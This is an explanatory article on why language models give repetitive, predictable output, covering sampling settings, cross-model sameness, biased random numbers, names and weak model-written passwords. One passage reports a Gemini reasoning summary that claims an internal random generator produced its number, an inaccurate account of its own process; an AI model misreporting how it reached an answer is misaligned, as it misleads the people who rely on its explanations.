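# Repetition and Predictability in Language Model Writing: Stock Phrases, Recurring Tropes and Non-Random Random Numbers

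## How a language model chooses words, and the kinds of repetition it shows

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is often easy to predict. The same words, sentence patterns, character names and plots turn up in answers to unrelated users, and a request for a random number tends to produce one of the same few numbers. This repetition may not matter to a user with one question, but it matters a lot to someone who wants fifty different story ideas, or who spends the day reading text that other people produced with the same assistant. Testing for repetition or reducing it requires some understanding of how a model chooses words.

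### From a prompt to a word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. In English, most tokens are whole words. Words in other languages tend to split into more tokens. In the textbook's German example, "Trägheit" (inertia) and "Energieinhalt" (energy content) are three tokens each.

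A language model starts from the prompt, the text that the user sends. The company behind an assistant usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before it. A neural network takes this text as input and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words, where "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

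The software then uses a random number to pick a token in proportion to its probability. In the example, any number from 0 up to 0.44 could stand for "all", any number from 0.44 up to 0.77 for "the", and so on. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the network computes a new distribution for the longer text. These steps repeat until the software picks a token that marks the end or the answer reaches a length limit.

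The draw is the only random step in this procedure. For a given text, the network computes the same distribution every time, apart from small hardware effects. If that distribution gives one word a 95% probability, a fair draw will return that word about 19 times out of 20. So an assistant can draw its words at random and still give nearly everyone the same answer.

### Temperature and top-p

Two common settings reshape the distribution before the draw. The first, temperature, divides every score by a number *T* before the softmax:

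$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

Here *u* is a token's score and *p* its probability. A temperature of *T* = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores and sharpens the distribution, while a higher one flattens it. Dividing the scores by *T* is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

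Suppose only three words can follow "The sky is": "blue" with probability 0.6, "grey" with 0.3 and "falling" with 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each square by 0.46 gives the first row below. At a temperature of 2 the power is one half, so the same steps apply to the square roots.

| Temperature | "blue" | "grey" | "falling" | Chance that two separate draws agree |
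|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely word approaches 1. Always picking that word is called greedy decoding, and it produces the same continuation every time from the same text. Raising the temperature has less effect than people tend to expect. It never changes how the words rank by probability, and it does little to flatten a very lopsided distribution. If "blue" had started at 0.99, with the other two words at 0.007 and 0.003, a temperature of 2 would still leave it at 0.88.

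Flattening also makes nonsensical tokens more likely. Unlike the three-word example, a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense at a given point. Each is very unlikely, but together they are probable enough to spoil a text. Slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture caricature the problem with the opening "The city of Paris is", which greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France" and unrestricted sampling continues with "accordion Tuesday gravel".

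Top-p, or nucleus sampling, cuts off this tail. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and rescales those probabilities before the draw. With *p* = 0.9 in the example above, "blue" and "grey" remain, with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, and "falling" can no longer occur. The set may hold one token where the next word is nearly certain, or a thousand where many words would do. The rival method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens everywhere, which is too many in some places and too few in others.

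### Base models and post-training

The probabilities in the distribution come from training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. A base model only continues documents, so anyone who wanted a summary or a translation from one had to write the prompt to look like a web document, according to the course slides of Berkeley CS 288 (2026). All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, which the textbooks also call instruction tuning, the model trains on example requests with suitable answers, often written by other models. In preference training, people or other models mark which of two answers is better, and the developers train the model towards the preferred kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two methods of preference training.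 Many developers also apply reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks. Post-training produces a system that responds to a person. In an example from the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the user types an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, and the post-trained model replies with a complete sentence naming George W. Bush and adds the dates of both terms.

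### Texts that repeat themselves

People use the word "repetition" for at least three different faults: a text can repeat itself, one model can give nearly identical answers whenever anyone sends it the same request, and models from different companies can give answers that resemble each other. Each fault needs its own test, and fixing one may not help with the others.

The early complaint about language models was that their text repeated itself. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a base model from 2019, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and generated the rest with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. Within a sentence, the output was repeating the name of the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México over and over. They then generated passages of up to 200 tokens with a range of methods and counted a passage as stuck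 if it ended in a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times. Greedy decoding got stuck in 73.66% of passages, compared with 0.36% for top-p sampling at 0.95 and 0.28% for human text.

Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase appears, the probability of its appearing again goes up. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. A procedure that always picks the most likely word therefore can't escape a repetition loop once one starts. Human writing rarely stays with highly probable words for long, and the researchers conjecture that this is because people are reluctant to state the obvious.

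The source of the tendency is less settled. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between looping and repetition in the training data, and greatly reduced the loops by dropping some of the model's attention to repeated words during training. This is broadly consistent with the feedback effect, since the model may pick up the tendency from the data and the decoding method then keeps the loop going. Loops still occur, and *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that transcribe images of documents, describes them as having no single root cause or direct fix.

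### Answers that repeat each other

In 2026, readers mostly complain that a text reads well from beginning to end but that they have read it before, under another name. On his weblog, the developer Simon Willison quotes Jack Despain Zhou, who describes finding Claude in a YouTube video, a conference talk and an inbox (Willison, 2026). The LessWrong post *llm style slop is absolutely everywhere* describes its writer telling a girlfriend every evening about the day's examples, recognisable from the word "silently" or from many short sentences in a row. These are anecdotes, and such readers are surely wrong about some of the texts they suspect.

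The evidence for the underlying sameness is stronger. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sent the request "Write a metaphor about time" to 25 models, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. They plotted the 1,250 answers so that those with similar meanings lay close together. The answers formed two main clusters, the larger containing versions of "time is a river" and the smaller containing versions of "time is a weaver".

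That picture combines two kinds of repetition. Jiang and colleagues use "intra-model repetition" for a single model returning to the same idea, and "inter-model homogeneity" for different models producing similar answers. Because of the second, a user who tires of the river metaphor and switches to a competitor's assistant will probably see it again. Different models sometimes even use the same wording. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American company, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The metaphor experiment used sampling settings close to those that had kept GPT-2 from looping, so settings that stop a text from repeating itself evidently do not make separate answers differ.

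A user who sees only one answer can't tell whether an assistant repeats itself. Suppose one assistant spreads its answers evenly over ten metaphors for time, including a river, and another gives the river nine times out of ten. If someone asks once and gets the river, either assistant could have produced it, and the sentence may be a good one. Telling the two apart takes independent calls, in which the same request is sent many times in fresh conversations. Asking again in the same conversation doesn't work, because the first answer is now part of the text from which the network computes the next distribution. Five independent calls to the second assistant would all return the river 59% of the time. With the first assistant, that would happen about once in 100,000 tries. The same is true of requests for a random number, since any one number looks as random as any other.

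Long, balanced answers can also hide repetition. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a survey, separates variety within a response from variety across responses, and reports that current models favour the first at the expense of the second. A person who asks about a disputed question might get four points of view and think the range is wide, even if everyone else who asks gets the same four.

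Repetition is not a fault when a question has only one right answer. Dhingra contrasts naming the capital of France, where any variation would be an error, with brainstorming, where variation is the goal. Code falls somewhere between, since two programs can look quite different and still give the same correct result. A fair test of repetition must therefore use requests that many different answers would satisfy equally well.

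### Where "LLM smell" comes from

Readers have begun to call such habits "LLM smells" (LLM stands for large language model). The phrase adapts "code smell", a programming term for a pattern that doesn't break a program but hints at an underlying problem. *The Patterns That Signal Your LLM Is Doing Something Wrong*, from the news site AI Productivity, credits software developers with borrowing the term. It is less reliable on the post it describes, because its list opens with sycophancy (a model's readiness to give in when a user pushes back), which other accounts of the post don't mention.

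*Various LLM Smells* (2026) is a personal blog post that was submitted to the programmers' forum Hacker News on 28 May 2026. The blogger had used a model to polish posts about mathematics. In passages quoted by *Recognizing Repetitive Patterns in LLM-Polished Writing*, a digest of the post, the blogger says the result felt "significantly better than my own writing" and did not look machine-made. About three months later, the blogger began to see exactly the same sentence structures elsewhere. A short summary by Latent Space, also titled *Various LLM Smells* (2026), lists among them too many punchlines, runs of short sentences and phrases of the form "X is the Y of Z".

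One commenter on Hacker News attributed the blogger's early enthusiasm to models looking very good at whatever the user is bad at. That may be part of the explanation, but the blogger's early judgment could also have been right. A sentence structure can be good in the first post and become tiresome only when it appears all over the web, and in the first month the blogger had only one blog to look at.

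Before May, the post *(AI) Smells on Medium* had already used the smell metaphor for machine-written articles on the publishing site Medium. On 30 April Willison quoted Andrew Kelley, the creator of the programming language Zig, who said that people who code with AI agents have "a certain digital smell". Kelley compared them to smokers, whose smell is obvious to any non-smoker in the room.

A smell in this sense is one reader's impression. People also write punchlines and short sentences, and did so long before language models existed. The term "tell" is stricter. It means a word, phrase or pattern that occurs much more often in model text than in comparable human text, which one can check by counting. In software research, "LLM code smells" are bad practices in programs that call a language model, and are unrelated to prose. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026)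 classifies them.

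## Testing whether a model can pick at random

If a model is repeatedly asked for a random number from 1 to 10, each number should come up a tenth of the time. Most requests that allow many good answers have no correct distribution like this. A tester can count how often a model's metaphor for time is a river, for example, but has no correct rate to compare the count with. Asking for random numbers is therefore the simplest test of whether a model's separate answers repeat each other, although a model that passes might still write repetitive stories.

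### How to run the test

1. Fix the wording of the request, including the form of the answer. Record the date, the model version, the system prompt, the temperature and the top-p.
2. Send the request many times as independent calls.
3. Count how often each answer comes back, and keep a separate count of refusals and malformed answers.
4. Compare the counts with the target, which for a random number is an equal share for every option.

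Suppose that 200 calls ask for a number from 1 to 10. The answer is 7 in 140 of them, and the other nine numbers share the remaining 60. A fair generator would return each number about 20 times. The chi-square statistic takes the gap between each observed count *O* and expected count *E*, squares it, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

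The number 7 contributes 120²/20 = 720. The other numbers, picked about 6.7 times each, together contribute 80, for a total of 800. A fair generator would exceed 21.7 in only 1% of such tests, so luck can't plausibly explain this result.

Chi-square shows only whether the choice is uneven. It also grows with the number of calls: 400 calls with the same proportions would give 1,600, although the model would be no less random. Shannon entropy measures the size of the problem:

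$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p* is the share of each answer. The entropy is 3.3 bits if ten answers are equally common and zero if the model gives the same answer every time. In the invented example it is about 1.8 bits. Raising two to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, here 3.6, as if the model were choosing fairly among three or four numbers instead of ten.

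Some researchers instead calculate the effective number from the collision probability, the chance that two answers are the same, which is the sum of the squared shares. In the example, this probability is 0.50, and its inverse gives an effective number of only 2.0, because squaring puts more weight on the most common answer. Effective numbers from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula. A third measure, total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change to make the counts even, which is 60% here.

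The number of calls has to grow with the number of options. A common rule for the chi-square test is to have an expected count of at least five per option, which means 50 calls for ten numbers and 500 for a hundred. With only 100 calls for a number from 1 to 100, a perfect generator would, by chance, leave about 37 numbers unused and have a total variation distance from uniform of about 0.37.

A tester can avoid this problem by calculating the probabilities directly if the model's weights are public. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) multiplied the probabilities of the tokens that spell each number, then multiplied the result by the probability that the answer ends there. Without that last factor, the total for 1 would include answers such as 17. To check the calculation, Ansari also sampled 5,000 answers from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, asked for a number from 1 to 30. Among valid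 answers, 15 was the most common, with a calculated probability of 57.9% and a share of 58.7% in the sample. Only about 14% of the sampled answers were a bare number in the right range, so malformed answers need to be counted separately.

### Asking for a thousand numbers at once

Asking for a thousand random numbers in one reply costs less than making a thousand separate calls, but each number in the list then depends on the numbers before it, so the model can balance the list as it goes. Separate users don't get this balancing, because each one in effect receives the first number of a new list.

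In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a digit from 0 to 9 in 1,024 independent calls. The probability that a fair generator would produce counts that uneven was below 10⁻³⁰⁰. When they put all the earlier answers into each new prompt, the counts were fairly even, but each answer tended to differ from the ones just before it. Even counts are therefore not enough to establish randomness, which also requires each answer to be independent of earlier ones. *B-score* (2025) describes a similar effect with questions that asked models to choose randomly among four options. In fresh conversations, models often gave one option more than half the time, and its share fell substantially when they could see their earlier answers.

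In the broadest comparison, *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested eleven models on fifteen probability distributions. These ranged from simple ones, such as a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 or a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time, to ones familiar mainly to statisticians, such as the Cauchy and F distributions. For every model and distribution, they requested 1,000 numbers in one reply and then made 1,000 independent calls for one number each, all at a temperature and top-p of 1.0. They used a chi-square test for discrete distributions and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous ones, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the sample and the target. A model passed if its p-value was above 0.01, a threshold at which a perfect generator would fail about once in a hundred tests.

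| Model | Distributions passed in one reply (of 15) | Passed in independent calls (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-OSS-120B | 2 each | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 3 27B | 1 each | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |

The median model passed one distribution in fifteen, or 7%, when it wrote a single list. In independent calls, ten of the eleven models passed none, and Llama 4 Scout passed only the 70/30 coin.

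These totals overstate the problem for most users. A test on 1,000 numbers can fail a model for a fairly small deviation, and few people could sample from an F distribution without a computer either. The result for the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is more informative. Zhao and colleagues measured how far the numbers would have to move, on average, to match the target. For GPT-4o that distance was 0.02 when it gave the numbers in one reply and 0.16 when each number came from an independent call. A program that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25, so the independent answers were closer to a constant than to random numbers.

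Balancing within a list also breaks down when the list is long enough. Zhao and colleagues varied the list length from 50 to 2,000 numbers for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, and the fit got steadily worse beyond 1,000. They also report a smaller decline as the number of independent calls increases, but this may well be noise, since a single call contains no information about how many others there will be.

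### Random choices inside a larger task

Many ordinary tasks include a random choice, such as where to put the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Zhao and colleagues had six of the models write 1,000 medical exam questions each, one per call, and the prompt asked for correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of them at C and 4.5% at A, so a student who knew no medicine could pass its exam, at a pass mark of 50%, by always marking C. GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini models also favour C.

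The second task was to write descriptions of people in coats for an image generator. The prompt stated US census percentages for gender and ethnicity, a distribution of heights and seven equally likely coat colours. All six models missed the targets:

- GPT-4o described men in 75.0% of cases and Llama 4 Scout in 2.8%. The target was 49.5%.
- GPT-4o made 33.5% of the people Asian, against a target of 6.5%, and none Hispanic, against 20%.
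- The heights had a standard deviation of 0.9 to 5.6 cm, depending on the model, when the prompt asked for 10 cm.
- Llama 3.3 gave 96% of its people green coats.

The prompt also contained a sample answer, a Hispanic woman of 165 cm in a blue coat, which may have distorted the results. GPT-4o returned no Hispanic people and almost no blue coats, while 97.2% of the people from Llama 4 Scout were women and 42.9% were Hispanic. The sample may have made similar answers less likely from GPT-4o and more likely from Llama 4 Scout. Zhao and colleagues also tested the four attributes one at a time on five models. The only pass in those twenty tests was DeepSeek-V3.2 on gender, so combining four targets in one prompt was not the main difficulty.

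Sometimes an opponent can exploit the imbalance. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows how often the model inspects each server will attack the one it inspects least. The attack would succeed 75% of the time against a model that followed the instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70.0% of 1,024 calls and server D in 0.1%, so an attack on D would succeed 99.9% of the time.

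### Favourite numbers

Informal tests of this kind are older than the large studies. In 2024 the data company Gramener asked three models for a number from 0 to 100 at a range of temperatures and published the charts as *LLMs have favorites numbers*. GPT-3.5 Turbo returned 47 most often, Claude 3 Haiku 42 and Gemini 1.0 Pro 72. Multiples of ten and repeated digits such as 33 were rare. The models are now outdated, and the test used only one prompt, so it can't show how much the wording mattered. According to the page, another company had found six months earlier that GPT-3.5 Turbo's most common answer was 42. A model's most common answer can evidently change while the product name stays the same, so testers should record the date and version.

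*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) was more systematic, with 75,600 calls across six models, three ranges, seven prompt languages and six temperatures. From 1 to 5 the usual answer was 3, and from 1 to 10 it was 7. From 1 to 100 the popular numbers included 37, 42, 47 and 73. Each combination had only 100 calls, which is enough for the two short ranges but few for 1 to 100, although some checks with 1,000 calls gave similar results. The study's "randomness index" is harder to use because it divides by the square root of the temperature, so the same set of answers would score twice as high at 0.5 as at 2.

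The prompt language made a large difference, so a result in one language may not hold in another. When asked for a number from 1 to 10 at a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in every English call, but in only 57% of French calls and 34% of Japanese ones. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models' answers also varied by language, using 50 calls per request. When asked to toss a coin, GPT-5.1 answered heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but answered heads in 90% of French calls.

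Zheng and colleagues also report near-perfect uniformity for most models on four-digit PINs, but 50 calls are too few to establish that. Even if all 50 PINs differ, their entropy is 5.6 bits, compared with 13.3 bits for 10,000 equally likely PINs. The finding shows at most that those models seldom repeated a PIN within 50 calls.

Studies consistently find that language models asked for a random number from 1 to 10 favour 7. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, got 7 in 97% of 200 calls to GPT-4o. Ansari calculated probabilities for post-trained models under 33 combinations of model and prompt format, and 7 was the most likely answer in 28 of them. Models agree much less on larger ranges. From 1 to 100, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls, but the most common picks of five other models that Jang and colleagues tested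 were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o picked 37 in 52% of calls.

Results from September 2026 suggest that newer models still do not pick numbers at random. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six systems for six different numbers from 1 to 49, calling each system 200 times and splitting the calls across four wordings. There are almost 14 million possible combinations, so 200 fair lottery draws would include a repeat in only about one in 700 experiments.

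| System | Valid tickets | Different tickets | Share of the commonest ticket | Effective number of options (of 49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 200 | 93 | 22.5% | 18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 196 | 36 | 26.0% | 13.5 |
| Mistral Large | 188 | 24 | 26.6% | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 200 | 8 | 50.5% | 12.4 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 200 | 30 | 68.0% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 200 | 36 | 38.0% | 9.9 |

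The last column uses the collision formula. Its values can't fall below 6, because every ticket holds six different numbers. In simulations, fair tickets scored above 46 at least 95% of the time. The lowest number on every system's most common ticket was 7, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the same most common ticket: 7, 14, 23, 31, 42, 48.

Averaging over prompt wordings hides large differences between them. Grok 4.5 gave its most common ticket in 8% of answers to a request for "random numbers" and in 72% when the request mentioned the lottery. Żatuchin left the sampling settings at each provider's undisclosed defaults and could not rule out that some providers had resent stored answers, which would produce repeats without a new draw. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems mention brands, but the raw answers are public, so anyone can recount them.

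### "Marcus"

Researchers can also test randomness with names, which is closer to fiction than testing with numbers. In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith made about 37,500 calls to five Claude models, half asking for a random male name and half for a random female name. "Marcus" made up 23.6% of the male names and "Amara" 14.3% of the female names.

Those percentages are averages over 360 combinations of model, prompt and added random text, so they don't describe what any particular user would see. In one combination, Claude Opus 4.5 with the plain prompt returned "Marcus" in all 100 calls. If the true rate were below about 97%, the chance of such a run would be less than 5%. Smith also put a different string of random characters into each prompt, and in one such version the same model returned "Marcus" all 111 times. Stored answers can't easily explain that run, because no two prompts were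 the same.

Measured by entropy, Sonnet 4.5 had an effective vocabulary of about 22 names, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had about 79 each. Smith's longer prompt, which asked the models to imagine all names from every culture as a flat distribution and pick one, more than doubled the number of different names overall. But it made Sonnet 4.5's choices less varied. "Amara" rose to 48% of the female names, and entropy fell from 3.9 to 3.1 bits.

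The right distribution is less clear for names than for numbers. A man picked at random from a crowd is more likely to be called James than Eberhard, so an even spread over all names isn't obviously right, and a chi-square test against an even spread would mean little. Still, a model that names every man Marcus doesn't match any reasonable distribution.

### Passwords

Repetition does the most direct harm when the answer is supposed to be secret. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular first gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please generate a password" in 50 fresh conversations. Only 30 of the 50 passwords were different, and one came up 18 times. The passwords still looked strong, with about 16 mixed letters, digits and symbols, and popular strength checkers rated one of them excellent.

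Irregular estimated from the frequency of characters at each position that the passwords had about 27 bits of entropy, compared with 98 for a truly random password of that length. Even 27 bits probably overstates their security. That figure would mean more than 100 million possibilities, but an attacker who tried the most common password first would have been right 36% of the time. The exact share depends on the settings, which were a temperature of 0.7 and no system prompt, but the same password also came up twice in ten calls at a temperature of 1.0.

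GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash repeated whole passwords much less often, but their passwords still followed clear patterns. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's started with the letter v. Using the token probabilities that OpenAI discloses, Irregular estimated that one 20-character password from GPT-5.2 had about 20 bits of entropy, which means it would take roughly a million guesses to crack. Fifty passwords per model is a small sample, but *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for 1,000 random 16-character strings from each of several models. Every model failed a test for evenly used characters.

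People can end up with a model-written password without asking a chatbot for one, because coding agents may create passwords when they set up databases and servers. Irregular found that these agents sometimes wrote the password themselves even though they could have run a proper generator. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran a secure command when asked to "generate" a password, but not when asked to "suggest" one. Irregular also searched the code-sharing site GitHub for typical fragments of model-written passwords and found dozens of matches, including test code and set-up instructions. It advises security teams to replace any password that a model may have written, and to use the operating system's random generator or a password manager instead.

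## Why a request for a random number gets a predictable answer

A language model that can define a uniform distribution and write a program to sample from one can still answer 7 when asked for a random number. The network only computes probabilities, and a separate program, the sampler, uses them to pick the answer. The pick is therefore fair only if the network gives every option the same probability.

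### What a fair pick requires

To pick a digit from 0 to 9 evenly at random, a model has to give each of the ten digits a probability of 10%. Longer numbers are harder. Suppose the model has to pick a number from 1 to 100 and writes it one digit at a time. Twelve of those numbers start with a 1 (1 itself, 10 to 19, and 100) and eleven start with each of the other digits, so "1" needs a probability of 12% and the others 11% each. After "1", the answer should end one time in twelve, continue with "0" two times in twelve, and continue with each other digit one time in twelve.

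Gu and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning agents avoid this problem because a separate program draws their actions. A language model's sampler draws tokens, which rarely match actions one to one. For example, "move left" and "move right" start with the same token.

To see the probabilities directly, they turned off reasoning in two small open models, asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and recorded the distribution over the first token. They did the same with the base models. The table gives the results for OLMo 3 7B in percent. The last column is calculated from the column before it.

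| Digit | Base model | Post-trained ("Think") | Post-trained, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 5.9 | under 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 69.4 | 40.5 |
| 4 | 13.6 | 4.4 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 12.4 | 8.3 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 11.7 | 15.5 | 19.1 |
| 8 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

The base model's probabilities are somewhat uneven, but no digit gets more than 14%. After post-training, "3" alone gets 69%. Qwen3-8B changes in the same way. Its base model gives every digit between 5% and 14%, while its post-trained version puts 97% of the probability on two digits.

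Raising the temperature doesn't fix this. At a temperature of 2, each probability is replaced by its square root before rescaling. The square root of 69.4 is 8.33 and the ten square roots add up to 20.6, so "3" still has a probability of about 40%, when a uniform choice would give it 10%. Even at a temperature of 10 it would have 15%, and that assumes the sampler could choose only among the ten digits. In practice it can choose from the whole vocabulary, and a higher temperature makes the other tokens more likely too. When Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 2.5 to 10, the samples still failed the statistical tests, and many answers no longer had a number in the requested place. Changing top-p and top-k didn't help either, which is unsurprising because both settings can only remove options. A top-p of 0.9 would leave only 3, 7 and 5 as options for the post-trained OLMo model.

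### When reasoning settles the answer

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. The sampler draws those tokens at random too, but this doesn't necessarily make the result fairer, because the reasoning can fix the answer before the final draw. In one example from Gu and colleagues, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning correctly gives each digit a one-in-ten chance, then settles on 7 as "random enough for this operation". Once that sentence is in the text, the network gives 7 a probability close to 1, so the final draw almost always produces 7. The answers would be fair only if the reasoning settled on each digit a tenth of the time.

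Another summary, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, describes running an internal random number generator and getting a 3, but the model answered 8. The network has no such generator. The summary may have left out a step between the 3 and the 8, but it is clearly an unreliable account of where the number came from.

With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B still picked 42 every time it had to choose a number from 1 to 100.

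Models can also state the right strategy and fail to carry it out. For example, the prompt for the server-patrol task in the previous section asked for equal probabilities, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models failed to choose that way. Choosing with equal probabilities would have held the attacker to a 75% success rate, but the attacker succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.5 Flash.

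### List order and earlier answers

Some of the bias comes from an option's position in the prompt, whatever the option is. Gu and colleagues asked for a random pick from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the answers favoured "up". When they changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", the answers favoured "left" and "right".

A model that always picks the first option listed can appear to choose at random when testers vary the order. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play a game with two options, and swapped the order of the options in half the prompts. When the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either option, Gemma 4 chose the first one listed in all 1,440 replies. Because the order was swapped, the totals for the two options were exactly equal. Testers should shuffle the options, but also check the counts for each order separately.

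A model that is nearly deterministic on each call can still produce even totals if its prompt includes its earlier answers, because it can choose digits it has not used recently. That probably explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro's counts were fairly even when the prompt included all its earlier digits. When Gu and colleagues included only the most recent digit, its answers switched back and forth between 7 and the low digits 1 and 2. Lists of 1,024 digits written in one reply sometimes repeated the same pattern every ten digits. Across many lists, the first digits were also unevenly distributed.

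West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found another sign of this balancing. They asked versions of Llama 3.1 for ten random numbers from 0 to 10. A truly random list most often contains three repeats, as did the base model's lists. Lists from the post-trained versions most often contained none. People also avoid repeats when they try to make up a random sequence.

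### Do models copy people?

People also tend to give predictable answers when asked for a number. In a study published in 1976, the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across this study and three earlier ones, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7, according to Ansari.

Kubovy and Psotka then varied the question. According to the newsletter The Ruffian, only about 17% of people chose 7 when the range was 6 to 15, and the share was similar when the researcher asked for a number from 0 to 9 and casually added "like 7". In a further test, 27.7% of people asked for a number in the twenties chose 27, but only 15.5% of those asked for one in the seventies chose 77. If 7 were popular simply because people think it lucky, these changes should not have mattered so much. Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people look for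 an answer that will seem spontaneous, and that 77, or a 7 that someone has just mentioned, seems too obvious. They conjectured that 7 usually seems spontaneous because it is not at the end of the range like 0 and 1, in the middle like 5, even like 2, 4, 6 and 8, or a multiple of 3 like 3, 6 and 9.

*A short note on number preference* argues for combining the cognitive and cultural theories, and describes the preference for 7 as established "at least in Europe and the USA". The preference also seems to depend on people being asked for a single number. In *Not all numbers are equal*, Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014) found that adults who produced long random sequences from 1 to 10 favoured small numbers.

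Language models may pick 7 because their training text contains the choices of people who wanted to look random. If so, base models should already favour 7 about as strongly as people do. The evidence supports this reasonably well. In Ansari's tests, 7 was the most likely answer from 1 to 10 in 11 of 16 base-model conditions. West and Potts drew 1,500 numbers from each of two Llama 3.1 base models, and 7 was again the most common, though by a much smaller margin than after post-training.

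The preference also seems about as strong in base models as in people. If 28.4% of people choose one digit out of ten, their choices have a total variation distance from uniform of at least 0.18. The median for Ansari's base models was 0.19. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from slightly different ranges (0 to 9 and 1 to 10) and the human figure is a minimum.

Post-trained models are far more predictable than people, with a median distance of 0.74. *Bongard* (2026) reports that seven of eight chat models answered 7 in 95–100% of trials when asked to roll a ten-sided die, and that four of them answered "heads" 40 times out of 40. Copying people might explain why the models favour 7, but no group of people is nearly that consistent.

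### What post-training changes

Ansari compared 15 base models with their post-trained versions on picking numbers from 1 to 30, and the answers became less uniform in all 15. The smallest increase in total variation distance from a uniform distribution was from 0.145 to 0.260. The largest was from 0.135 to 0.966, in Gemma 3 4B, which gave 17 a probability of 99.96% after post-training. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. The base models also needed a different prompt, with two worked examples, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it, given how large some of the increases were.

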